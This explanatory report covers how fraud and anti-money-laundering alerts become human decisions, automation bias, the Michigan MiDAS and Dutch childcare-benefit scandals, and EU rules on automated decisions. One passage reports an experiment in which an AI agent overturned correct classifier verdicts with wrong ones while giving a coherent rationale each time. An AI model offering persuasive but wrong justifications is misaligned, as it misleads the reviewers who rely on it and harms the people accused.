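# Visual analytics and human decisions in AI-assisted financial fraud investigation

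## How a fraud alert becomes a decision

Banks, payment companies and public bodies use software to search their records for signs of fraud and money laundering. Fraud here means deception for money, such as spending on a stolen card number. Money laundering means disguising where criminal money came from, and anti-money laundering (AML) covers the checks, monitoring and reporting that firms must do to help detect it. When a rule or a statistical model finds a match, it raises an alert, which is a flag on a transaction, an account or a person. An investigator (many organisations say "analyst") examines the alert and decides what to do, or recommends a decision to someone more senior. Some systems act on the alert without an investigator.

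The evidence for or against an alert is usually spread across several places, and visual analytics can help investigators pull it together. Visual analytics combines computation with interactive visual displays to help people reason about data. Examples include a map of a cardholder's purchases that the investigator can filter by date and a diagram of linked accounts that expands with each click. A display's usefulness depends on what the investigator is trying to decide, and one alert can lead to several different decisions.

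### From score to case file

Suppose somebody uses a credit card 500 miles from the cardholder's home. *FIA Framework* (Shuster, Zloof and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to explain its AI assistant for card-fraud work. A person would follow much the same steps.

Detection comes first. The bank or card network gives the purchase a risk score, using rules, a predictive model or both, and a score above a threshold raises an alert. A rule is a plain condition, such as cash deposits above $10,000 in a day. A model may compare the purchase with the customer's own history or with a group of similar customers. Using software to process personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as how likely a customer is to be laundering money, is called profiling. People raise alerts too. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US regulators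 wrote for bank examiners, lists observant staff and law enforcement inquiries alongside automated systems. At this stage there is little evidence beyond the amount, time, place, merchant, and the rule or score that set off the alert.

Triage is the quick sort that follows. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) lists three possible outcomes, which are to dismiss the alert, keep monitoring, or escalate to a full investigation. The paper is about AML, but the evidence it lists would be just as useful for fraud. The investigator looks at why the alert fired, the transactions around it, the counterparties (whoever is on the other side of each payment), and the customer file, which includes the customer's line of business and notes from when the account opened. The investigator also checks earlier alerts on the same customer and what colleagues concluded about them. Three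 dismissed travel alerts in the past year would make the 500-mile purchase much less alarming.

If the alert survives triage, an iterative investigation begins. In the example from Shuster and colleagues, the investigator first maps the past week's purchases and finds two clusters, one near the cardholder's home and one near the suspicious purchase. Either a holiday or a thief's shopping trip could explain the second cluster, so the investigator checks the timing. A purchase near home twenty minutes before one 500 miles away suggests that two people are using the same card number. Device records can also help, because a phone that logs in to a dozen unrelated accounts is hard to explain innocently. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) notes that a transaction may look ordinary alone while the pattern of accounts and transfers around it points to coordination. The investigator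 can also call the customer and ask.

Someone then writes a report on the case. Shuster and colleagues say that senior managers, lawyers and the police may act on this report, and that the bank usually feeds the result back into the detection system as a new rule or as training data. An investigator's mistake can therefore carry over into the next version of the model.

The person who decides may never have seen the raw evidence. In the process that FFIEC describes for reports of suspected crime, the investigator documents a conclusion and a recommendation for a final decision maker, either one person or a committee. A large bank may give each step to a separate department, while one employee at a small bank may handle several. This process is human-in-the-loop, meaning that a person takes part before the result takes effect. If the bank's software blocks a card at once and an investigator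 reviews the block the next morning, the review comes after the block has taken effect. The term also doesn't specify how much the person contributes, which is a central question in European law on automated decisions.

### Fraud work and AML work

The 500-mile purchase is a fraud case. It has a possible victim, the money is leaving now, and whether the cardholder made the purchase is a factual question that the cardholder can usually answer.

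Anti-money-laundering (AML) work is slower and less clear-cut. The customer is often the suspect, nobody contacts the bank to complain, and the result is often a suspicious activity report (SAR), a confidential report of suspected crime from a firm to the authorities. FFIEC tells US banks that they need only know, suspect or have reason to suspect a crime, because investigating and confirming it is law enforcement's job. The bank may never learn whether it was right, which makes AML alerts much harder to learn from than card fraud alerts.

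An unusual pattern is not enough to make activity suspicious. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some criminals split their deposits to stay below that threshold, a practice called structuring. A monitoring rule will reasonably flag a run of deposits at $9,500. But FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, said in joint answers with the banking regulators that transactions near the threshold do not by themselves require a suspicious activity report (SAR) (FinCEN, 2025). The bank also needs some reason to think the customer is trying to avoid the reporting rule. A shopkeeper who deposits about $9,500 a week because that is what the shop takes in gives the bank no such reason. Investigators use most of their judgement to decide whether unusual activity is suspicious.

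The same case often involves both fraud and AML work. A scam victim's bank sees a fraud against its customer, while the bank that receives the money may be holding criminal proceeds and so has AML duties. Many banks have separate fraud and AML departments, and the FFIEC wants them to keep talking to each other, partly so that nothing is missed.

### Why most alerts are wrong

A false positive is an alert on activity that is in fact legitimate. Even a good model produces a great many of them, because fraud is rare. Take 1,000,000 transactions, of which 0.1% are fraudulent. That makes 1,000 frauds and 999,000 legitimate transactions. Say the model catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags only 1% of everything else:

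- true alerts: 90% of 1,000 = 900
- false alerts: 1% of 999,000 = 9,990
- share of alerts that are right: 900 / (900 + 9,990) ≈ 8%

So even though this model correctly clears 99% of legitimate transactions, an investigator should expect eleven out of twelve of its alerts to be false alarms. The inputs are made up, but the fraud rate is plausible. In PaySim, a simulated set of 6.4 million mobile-money transactions that Sharma used for testing, 0.129% are fraudulent.

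Catching more fraud barely raises the share of correct alerts, which would reach only about 9% even if the model caught all 1,000 frauds. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% instead would raise that share to 47%, but the simple way to do that with the same model is to raise the threshold, which lets more fraud through.

In a survey of 505 financial-crime professionals for Nasdaq Verafin's *2026 Global Financial Crime Report* (2026), respondents estimated that false alerts take up 27% of their teams' hours on average, and 40% or more in one team in five. The exact figure deserves some caution because these are estimates from an online survey and the publisher sells software to reduce the problem. If real queues resemble the worked example, though, 27% is surprisingly low, and teams must be closing most false alerts quickly. Vendors want AI agents to do this quick sorting, and Nasdaq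 scheduled one for AML triage for the second half of 2026.

### Following the machine, and missing what it missed

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what the machine misses, when other evidence should lead elsewhere.

In the earlier example of the cardholder 500 miles from home, the account history shows a train ticket to that city and a hotel deposit, both undisputed and on the same card. The model still gives the purchase a very high score, and the investigator blocks the card because of that score, despite the evidence on the screen. The cardholder now can't pay for the hotel.

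A written explanation can make this worse. Sharma had an AI agent review cases on which a fraud classifier was unsure. On a balanced sample, the agent was right 65.0% of the time, compared with 71.7% for the classifier alone. Where the two disagreed, the agent mostly replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. It gave a coherent rationale each time, which shows that such a rationale is poor evidence of a correct verdict. No human reviewers took part, so the experiment didn't measure how many people would have accepted the agent's wrong answers.

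The second kind of error is harder to notice. A thief tests a stolen card number with a few tiny purchases, all of which score below the model's alert threshold. The same week, an investigator opens the account because of an unrelated alert. The investigator clears that alert and scrolls past the tiny purchases because nothing on the screen marks them.

A system's failure to raise alerts can go unquestioned for years. MoneyAge's *Starling Bank fined £29m by FCA for customer screening failings* reports that the British bank became aware in January 2023 that its automated screening had, since 2017, checked customers against only a fraction of the sanctions list. This case involved sanctions screening, but fraud detection carries the same risk because an empty alert queue looks the same whether the customers are clean or the system has failed to flag them.

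One partial remedy is to review some transactions at random, whatever their score, which Shuster and colleagues describe as routine in card fraud. This takes a lot of reviewers' time. The model in the worked example misses 100 frauds in a million transactions, so a reviewer would have to read about 10,000 random transactions to find one of them.

The base rate also encourages investigators to distrust the system's alerts. An investigator who dismissed every alert in that example without reading it would be right 92% of the time, but would let through all 900 frauds the system had detected.

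### Five decisions

What the bank can do with an alert ranges from a pause of a few hours to a mark against someone's name.

Holding a payment is the mildest decision an alert can lead to. In the UK, a payment firm may delay certain outgoing transfers for up to four business days. *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), from the Financial Conduct Authority, the financial regulator, sets out the conditions. By the end of the next business day, the firm must have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer has committed fraud or dishonesty. It must normally tell the payer about the delay and the reason, and it must release the money as soon as it is satisfied that the payment should go ahead. The hold affects the payer and whoever is waiting for the money. It is easy to undo, but the delay may still do harm. The firm owes the payer any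 interest and charges the delay caused, but nothing for other losses, such as a missed investment.

Closing a false alert has almost no consequences, but closing a correct one harms the victim and perhaps the next victim too, even though it feels like doing nothing. The bank can reopen a closed alert at any time, but in practice someone needs a reason to look again, and the record may be short. FFIEC's manual still advises banks to document why they did not file a SAR, but FinCEN says in its newer answers that US law does not require this, and that a short statement is usually enough for banks that choose to do so. A dismissal also becomes one of the "earlier alerts" in the next triage, so one careless closure can make the next one easier.

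Filing a suspicious activity report (SAR) gives a person's name to the authorities, and the bank may not tell that person about the report. FFIEC calls the decision to file an "inherently subjective judgment". A US bank generally has 30 days to file, or up to 60 if it can't identify a suspect. FFIEC counts from when a review finds the activity suspicious, which may be well after the software flagged it. Because of the secrecy, and because federal law shields the bank from civil liability for filing, the subject has no practical way to contest a mistaken SAR. There is also no penalty to appeal, since the report only records a suspicion. The secrecy is narrower than many banks have assumed. *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), from FinCEN and the banking regulators, confirms that a bank may discuss the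 transactions themselves, and may say that it placed a hold or closed an account because of suspected fraud, as long as it doesn't reveal that a SAR exists.

Refusing or dropping a customer does more immediate damage. Direct debits stop, and the customer has to find another bank. In *New rules to stop banks from unfairly closing your account*, written for the consumer organisation Which?, Cavaglieri reports that UK banks closed an estimated 408,000 accounts in 2023–24, up from 45,091 in 2016–17. It isn't clear how many of those closures involved suspected fraud. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, received 3,858 complaints about closed or refused accounts that year, and its uphold rate was 36%. Cavaglieri still warns customers that a bank is unlikely to reverse its decision.

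For contracts from 28 April 2026, the UK government raised the notice period for closing an account from two months to 90 days and required a clear written explanation. These rules do not apply where a bank must close the account to meet its financial-crime obligations, according to the law firm Gherson's *De-banking update*. A customer whose account is closed after a fraud or AML alert may therefore get neither the notice nor the explanation.

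Declaring someone a fraudster is the hardest of the five to contain, because other organisations act on it. In the UK, a firm can record a marker alleging fraud with Cifas, whose database other firms check when people apply to them. The marker doesn't appear on a credit report, so, as Cavaglieri explains, people can be rejected repeatedly without knowing why. They have to ask Cifas for their data to find out. If they want the marker removed, they have to complain to the firm that recorded it, then to Cifas, then to the Ombudsman. Public bodies make the same kind of finding about people who claim benefits, and the finding can lead to a demand for repayment and a penalty.

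## Benefit-fraud systems in Michigan and the Netherlands

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan let software decide whether unemployment claimants had committed fraud. In the same period, the Dutch tax office used a predictive model to choose which parents' childcare benefits its staff would check. It did so during a crackdown in which it wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents. Courts, regulators and the agencies' own reviewers have since examined both systems and shown what staff could see and what they were free to decide.

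### From a wage mismatch to a fraud finding

The Michigan system, MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System), followed fixed if-then rules, called "logic trees", and did not learn from data. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency wrote the rules, and a software company, FAST Enterprises, coded them. Five claimants later sued in federal court, in a case called Cahoo. The court's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* (Eastern District of Michigan, December 2020) describes the process in detail.

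MiDAS first looked for a mismatch between the wages an employer had paid and what the claimant had reported. Some mismatches came from the agency's own arithmetic. People claim unemployment benefits by the week, but the agency often had only a total for the quarter, so it spread that total evenly over all 13 weeks. Take someone who earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other eight:

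- real pay: $1,300 a week for five weeks, then nothing
- pay after averaging: $6,500 / 13 = $500 in every week
- apparent undeclared pay: $500 in each of the eight weeks on benefits

This claimant truthfully reported no earnings, and the agency's records now show eight false reports.

MiDAS then issued a questionnaire. Claimants who dealt with the agency online had 10 days to answer, and those who used the post had 14. If a claimant didn't answer, the system recorded by default that they had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. Some of the multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of intentional fraud, even when the claimant indicated that any false information was unintentional. MiDAS had no way to assess intent, which distinguishes fraud from a mistake.

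The agency did not tell people on the questionnaire what would happen if they failed to return it, although CSG, a consulting firm that managed the project, had advised it to. The agency also ignored CSG's advice that MiDAS should only recommend decisions, with an examiner reviewing each one. Under CSG's design, however, examiners would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the software, which would likely have led to automation bias. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the consequences seemed too punitive.

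MiDAS usually made its findings at night. It then sent the claimant a bill and two notices that had the same title and form number but different contents. In one notice, the agency explained why it thought it had overpaid. In the other, it accused the claimant of misleading it, without explaining why it thought this was deliberate. The bill was for the overpayment plus a penalty of two or four times that amount, depending on whether the overpayment reached $500. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. Many learned of the finding only after the deadline, but the notices didn't mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for good cause. MiDAS then issued demands for payment with interest and intercepted tax refunds. If that didn't cover the debt, the agency took money from the person's wages.

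Patti Cahoo, for whom the case is named, had stopped claiming benefits in June 2013. The questionnaire appeared in her online account in May 2014, after a former employer disputed her eligibility. She didn't answer, and a year later the agency billed her $34,475, including $28,380 in penalties. She told the court she hadn't known about the questionnaire, but admitted she sometimes deleted the agency's emails. People who no longer receive benefits have little reason to read the agency's messages, so failing to answer was weak evidence of fraud.

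### How often the findings were wrong

People inside the agency had doubts early on. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran its policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the fraud logic trees and that his advice "went unheeded". In August 2015 the agency's director switched off automatic fraud findings after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* (2021). The next month the U.S. Department of Labor told her that an automated system may not make fraud findings, and that every finding needs a complete investigation in which the claimant can rebut the allegations. She disputed that the rules had ever prohibited automated findings.

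The agency then reviewed roughly 50,000 fraud cases, involving about 40,000 people, in two batches that had very different error rates.

More than 20,000 of the cases were fully automated, and the agency reviewed them in 2016. The fraud finding was wrong in 93% of them, a figure that a later director of the agency cited in Metro Times. The review covered nearly all the automated cases, so sampling error is a minor concern. Michigan Public (2016) reported that Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, called the error rate outrageous and pressed the state to review all the other cases too.

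The other 28,000 or so cases had "some level of staff involvement", according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of them and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%. This interim figure covers about half the cases, and those reviewed first may not have been typical of the rest.

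Nobody assigned cases to staff or software at random, so the staff cases may have had half the error rate because they were stronger to begin with. Staff involvement could also be minimal. An employee opened three fraud cases against Kristen Mendyk, another of the Cahoo plaintiffs. In the log, the later stages are marked "batch", the label for an automatic step. MiDAS moved the cases from pending to closed within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The agency's witness still testified that an examiner had made the findings.

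Greater employee involvement did not guarantee a correct finding either. In Michelle Davison's file, employees' names appear beside every stage but one. The agency had sent her questionnaire to an address where, she testified, she probably no longer lived, and a later notice came back as undeliverable. She gave the agency a new address in December 2014, but it issued another fraud finding against her in January 2015 without resending the questionnaire. She won on appeal more than two years later.

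Most of the errors behind the 6,872 reversals came from missing evidence that somebody could have asked for. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter, a practice that the Department of Labor later disallowed. In another 15%, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. In 7.5%, relevant information had arrived after the decision and nobody had acted on it. In 5%, there had been no overpayment, which rules out fraud by definition.

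A reversal does not always mean that the claimant was innocent. The agency reversed the wage-averaging cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often didn't, so it probably cleared some people who had hidden earnings. Bridge Michigan describes all 40,000 people as having made valid claims, but that number is too high, because the agency had upheld more than half of the staff cases it rechecked. If it upheld the remaining staff cases at the same rate, it wrongly found fraud in somewhat more than 30,000 of the 50,000 cases.

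### What the lawsuits settled

The most direct relief came from an earlier federal lawsuit, Zynda v. Arwood. To settle it, the state agreed to suspend collection under the automated system and review the system's findings. Michigan later passed a law against fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

The state-court case, Bauserman, concerned whether people could claim damages from the state. Grant Bauserman received notices in December 2014 claiming that he owed $19,910. He protested on time through the agency's website, but the agency still intercepted his tax refund the following June. In September 2015 it concluded that he had been entitled to his benefits, declared its earlier findings "null and void", and returned the money. Bauserman and his fellow plaintiffs alleged that the agency had taken their property without due process, meaning fair notice and a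 chance to be heard. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people can claim damages from the state for violations of the Michigan constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or that branch has provided an adequate remedy. The vote was 4–3, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022).

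The ruling allowed the claim to proceed but did not decide whether the agency had violated anyone's rights. The two sides then settled, so no court in the case decided that question. Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the state agreed to pay $20 million to about 3,000 people and that a court approved the deal in January 2024. The payments average roughly $6,700 each and went to well under a tenth of the people whose cases the agency reviewed.

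Cahoo resolved less, but it produced a useful ruling on human involvement. FAST and CSG argued that human examiners had decided at least four of the five plaintiffs' cases, so automation had not injured them. The District Court rejected this argument because staff and software had applied the same logic trees. These required a fraud finding whenever a claimant failed to return the questionnaire, so an examiner's involvement added little to the decision.

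The plaintiffs did worse on appeal in 2023, when the federal appeals court granted immunity to the two agency supervisors who were still defendants (FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*). By then the lower-court judge had refused to let the case proceed as a class action, and only four plaintiffs remained. None of the four had ongoing benefits cut off. The agency had sent each of them notices offering a right to appeal months or years before it took any money, and no earlier case clearly established that this was unlawful. The appeals court expressly left open whether the questionnaires and notices violated due process, and the automated findings themselves were not part of the appeal. Claims against the two companies were still pending.

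### The Dutch model and the people who reviewed its selection

In the Netherlands, the government pays part of parents' childcare costs, from a third for high earners to 96% for those on low incomes. The tax office's benefits department pays in advance and works out the exact entitlement afterwards, which is convenient for parents but exposes the department to fraud. Fighting organised fraud became a higher priority after a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands to claim benefits in their names.

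From 2013 the department used what it called a risk-classification model to decide which applications its staff should check. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) investigated the model and published its findings in July 2020 in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. Unlike MiDAS, the model learned from past applications, which staff had classed as correct or incorrect. It scored new applications from 0 to 1 by how closely they resembled the incorrect ones, using several dozen indicators such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre.

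Each month the model scored all applications, and staff manually checked the 100 with the highest scores. The department also described the rule slightly differently, as selecting every application above 0.8 plus those with the next highest scores. Low-scoring applications went through automatically. A high score could delay the parent's payments, and the department usually asked for supporting documents.

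One of the indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Not having Dutch citizenship raised the score, though the department's director told investigators that it was never enough on its own to produce a high score. The model counted people with both Dutch and another nationality as Dutch, and it didn't distinguish between foreign nationalities. The authority's documents show the indicator in use from March 2016 to October 2018, but the tax office said it had been in use since 2013. The department dropped it because it no longer helped to predict errors, not because it was unfair.

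Nationality has some bearing on childcare benefit because foreigners must live in the country lawfully to qualify. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence and treated being foreign as a risk in itself. The authority concluded that a less intrusive use of data would have been enough, and found the nationality indicator unlawful and discriminatory. When Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) described the model as racial profiling, the government replied that checking for citizenship did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty rejected this distinction, which seems to make no difference to a foreign parent whose score went up.

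The tax office confirmed in writing that the employee checking an application did not know why the system had selected it. Employees could see what the parent had entered, including nationality, and could contact the parent, but they could not see which indicators had produced the score. Automation bias may also have affected their judgements, but that is easier to test in an experiment than to establish afterwards in an inquiry.

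Even perfect reviewers could not have removed the bias. Suppose that equal numbers of Dutch and foreign parents apply and that both groups make mistakes equally often. Because of the citizenship indicator, this month's 100 applications include 80 from foreign parents and 20 from Dutch parents. The reviewers judge every one correctly and find mistakes in a quarter of each group:

- foreign parents caught: 25% of 80 = 20
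- Dutch parents caught: 25% of 20 = 5

Even though every individual decision in this example is right, foreign parents are four times as likely to face a penalty for the same behaviour. They also make up 60 of the 75 innocent parents whose payments may be late. Checking the pile more carefully won't reveal the Dutch parents who made the same mistakes, because they are not in it. Since 20 of the 25 bad applications came from foreigners, the results seem to confirm that foreigners are a higher risk, and if staff add those results to the training data, the next version of the model may learn the same pattern. In the real system this loop evidently did not keep reinforcing itself, since the indicator had lost its predictive value by 2018, but it had already affected people by then.

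### Harm from the model, the rules and the officials

The model was probably responsible for only a small part of the scandal. At 100 applications a month, it would have sent staff fewer than 7,000 cases between the start of 2013 and October 2018. Amnesty International reported that 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims by mid-2021. This comparison is rough, because the department may have checked more than 100 applications in some months and not everyone who came forward had a valid claim. But Amnesty also calls the model a small, though important, part of the story, and it does not attribute all of the harm to discrimination.

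Much of the damage came from rules that turned small mistakes into ruinous debts. The tax office could reclaim the entire benefit over a missing signature on the childcare contract, or a late or incomplete payment of the parent's own share of the costs. Consider a low-income family with childcare costs of €20,000 a year. The benefit covers 96% of this, or €19,200, and the family pays the remaining €800. If the family paid only €700, it could owe the government €19,200. A high-earning family with the same bill and €100 shortfall would owe about €6,700. The rules would therefore have hit poor families hardest even without a model.

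Once Dutch officials had labelled parents as fraudsters, they automatically added a label of "deliberate intent or gross negligence" if the parents had received more than €10,000 a year or owed more than €3,000. Nobody checked for intent. The extra label barred parents from repaying in instalments, and the tax office used the €3,000 threshold simply to get through thousands of requests faster. Michigan's software had skipped the question of intent in a similar way, but in the Netherlands officials adopted the shortcut themselves. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. The tax office also had to show that its new fraud-detection methods recovered enough money to pay for themselves, which gave it a reason to keep collecting whether or not the accusations were true.

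Officials also profiled people without using the model. In 2014, after colleagues found false tax deductions in the returns of 120 to 150 people, linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam, the benefits department pulled the records of everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had recently applied for benefits. The list included 6,047 applicants for childcare benefit. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could not determine why a tip about at most 150 people led to such a large search. Amnesty describes it as an investigation of all 6,047. The tax office said that no further investigation of these applicants followed, but the authority could not confirm this. The tax office also conceded that the search had been disproportionate. The department ran a similar search on Bulgarian applicants, which returned 363 names, and classed 246 of them as risky.

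In July 2017 the Dutch tax office told the data protection authority that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for checks. In April 2019 the director of its benefits department admitted that this had been incorrect or incomplete. The authority found that the department had broken the law by keeping data on second nationalities and by using nationality in its model and in searches for organised fraud. It classed both uses as discriminatory. The state secretary for finance accepted these conclusions, according to Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021). Computable reported that the authority fined the finance ministry €2.75 million. By then the Dutch government had resigned over the scandal, in January 2021. It offered each wrongly accused parent at least €30,000.

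### What a reviewer would have needed to see

A rule requiring a person to take part in the decision would have prohibited Michigan's fully automated findings, but it would have done little for Dutch parents, whose cases already went to a civil servant. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, has the same limitation.

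In Michigan, examiners lacked evidence about the individual claimant. They needed week-by-week pay from the employer or payslips instead of the quarterly average. Even without those records, a simple chart would have raised suspicion. For Khadija Cole, another of the Cahoo plaintiffs, the agency recorded earnings of exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks and an overpayment of exactly $362 in each. Real pay can be that regular, but averaging also produces a flat line across a quarter, so an examiner who saw one would know to ask for payslips. (Cole later admitted fraud in a settlement during her bankruptcy, so her case illustrates the method and not a proven error.) Examiners also needed the claimant's account of their intent and evidence of whether the questionnaire had reached them, such as returned mail or an unopened online message. Above all, examiners needed permission to conclude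 that someone had made a mistake or had never received the form, because better evidence could not change the outcome while the logic trees were in force.

A Dutch reviewer also needed evidence about the individual parent, starting with the reasons for the score. A reviewer who saw that citizenship had raised the score could have ignored that factor and judged the application on its documents. But by then the application had already been selected for review, and the parent's payments might already have been on hold. An explanation of one score also would not have shown how many similar applications had gone through unchecked.

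Spotting the bias required comparing the share of foreigners among all applicants with their share among the applications the model selected, and comparing each group's error rate in a random sample chosen without the model. Visual analytics could show these figures side by side, but the viewer would also need the power to change the model, which the employee checking applications did not have. The same applies to a bank investigator reviewing anti-money-laundering alerts, where discrimination is also a concern. Because the Dutch rules could make a family repay everything over a missing signature, even a reviewer with perfect information would have needed the discretion to ask for the signature instead.

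NL Times reported in May 2026 that a Dutch commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

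## Uber's fraud suspensions and the EU rule on automated decisions

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended some European drivers' accounts for suspected fraud before anyone at the company had looked at their cases. The drivers could not earn money through Uber while suspended. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, which had earlier investigated the childcare-benefit model, fined Uber almost €825 million over these suspensions and others based on low customer ratings. Uber is contesting the fine.

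Uber's process for handling suspected fraud by drivers was similar to that of a bank's fraud department. Software applied rules to drivers' behaviour and raised an alert, the company suspended the account, and a small risk team decided whether to close it permanently. Over five years, two Dutch courts and the regulator each considered whether people or software were making the decisions.

### What Article 22 prohibits

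Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from decisions that are based solely on automated processing, which can include profiling, and that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The article is worded as a right, but the EU's Court of Justice interprets it as a ban, so a firm can violate it even if the person never objects.

Ending a contract or refusing a benefit has a legal effect. A "similarly significant" effect is harder to define. In their guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities consider how long the effect lasts and whether it excludes the person from something important. Losing an income clearly counts. One failed card payment in a supermarket probably doesn't, though the same block could be serious for someone stranded abroad.

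An alert that only puts a case in an investigator's queue normally has no such effect. The Amsterdam District Court drew a similar line in March 2021, in a case about Ola, another ride-hailing company. It found a significant effect where Ola's software automatically deducted money from drivers for invalid rides, but found that the drivers had not shown one for the system that detected irregularities (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021, *The Ola & Uber judgments*).

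Even when a decision is fully automated and serious, a firm may leave it to software in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards
- the person has explicitly consented

A firm that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. If the firm relies on a law instead, that law must contain the safeguards, which Article 22 doesn't list. Tighter limits apply to using sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. Nationality is not on the GDPR's list of sensitive data, so these limits would not automatically have covered the citizenship indicator in the Dutch benefits model.

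The GDPR does not always require a person to make the final decision. If an exception applies, a bank can let software block an account, then offer a human review.

The explicit consent exception is a poor fit for a bank's fraud decisions, because consent has to be free and a bank would hardly let customers opt out of fraud checks. The contract exception is more promising for card payments, since nobody can review a purchase in the second or two before it must be approved or declined. It is much weaker for closing an account, which can usually wait for someone to read the file.

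The remaining option is authorisation by law, for which banks often cite Recital 71. Recitals are the introductory notes to an EU law, which help courts interpret it but create no rules. Recital 71 gives fraud and tax-evasion monitoring as an example of a purpose for which a law may authorise automated decisions. This does not exempt fraud detection in general, because the bank still needs a law that authorises the decision, and a duty to look for fraud does not obviously authorise software to punish people for it. Recital 71 also mentions a right to an explanation of the decision and calls for firms to use sound statistical methods and prevent discrimination. Article 76(5) of the EU's new AML Regulation deals with automated decisions directly, and the UK has replaced its version of Article 22.

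### The proposal to amend it

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) describes the change as turning an individual right into a set of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The new text would also make clear that a firm may decide by software alone even if a person could have made the decision, which would make the contract exception easier to use. PPC Land suggests that the Uber case would have looked different under this text. That may be true, but Uber would still have needed an exception and its accompanying safeguards.

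The EU's member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, seem less keen. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a Council draft that appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22 (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The Council settled its position on 21 October 2026, as announced in its *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists the GDPR changes in that position, such as new wording on pseudonymised data and a later deadline for reporting data breaches. None of the listed changes concerns automated decisions, which fits EDRi's reading of the earlier draft, but the list is a summary and may leave out some changes.

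The law has not changed yet. The Council and the European Parliament will start negotiating once the Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The package was still in the Parliament in mid-November, when the German site netzpolitik.org published *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*.

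That article covers a study for the European Trade Union Institute by Ponce Del Castillo and le Bonniec, who applied the Commission's proposal to past cases, including the Uber ones. They also worried about another change, which could let a company refuse a request for personal data if the person wants it as evidence in an employment dispute. Uber's drivers based their cases on such requests.

### Reasons for requiring a person

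When the Commission explained a forerunner of Article 22 in 1992, it warned of automation bias. It said that a computer's output looks so objective that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. This is an odd reason for a rule that bans only decisions made with no human involved, because the Commission was worried about people who defer to the computer.

The more practical argument is that people can correct errors the software cannot detect. In Michigan, an examiner could have noticed from returned mail that a claimant never saw the questionnaire.

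To contest an accusation, people also need someone to appeal to who can consider facts the system didn't collect. PPC Land reports that in a survey by the Dutch authority, nearly two in five residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention.

Having a named employee decide whether a customer committed fraud also provides accountability, because a court or a manager can ask that employee to explain the decision. This only works if the employee had a real choice. Otherwise, the firm can blame the employee for a decision its software made.

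The argument from dignity holds even if a model would reach the right answer more often than a person. An accusation of fraud is a claim about what someone meant to do, and many people feel that they are owed a hearing by somebody who can understand their reasons. How much weight this should have relative to accuracy is a matter of values. A hurried official ticking boxes also shows the accused little respect, so the argument supports giving them a hearing more than it supports merely having a person sign off on the decision.

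Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks that rules like this can make matters worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that staff be free to depart from the algorithm, and others require meaningful human involvement. Green argues that nearly all of them rely on people to judge when an algorithm is wrong, which people are bad at. In experiments, people follow wrong outputs and override correct ones, and telling them to be careful doesn't reliably help.

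If that is right, a human oversight requirement fails and also legitimises the flawed system, because the agency can tell critics that a person always has the last word. When something goes wrong, the employee who approved the result is blamed instead of the people who bought and designed the system. Green would instead require the agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that there is evidence the planned oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case and decide whether to approve it.

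The Dutch benefits scandal supports Green, because the human checks did nothing about whom the model selected.

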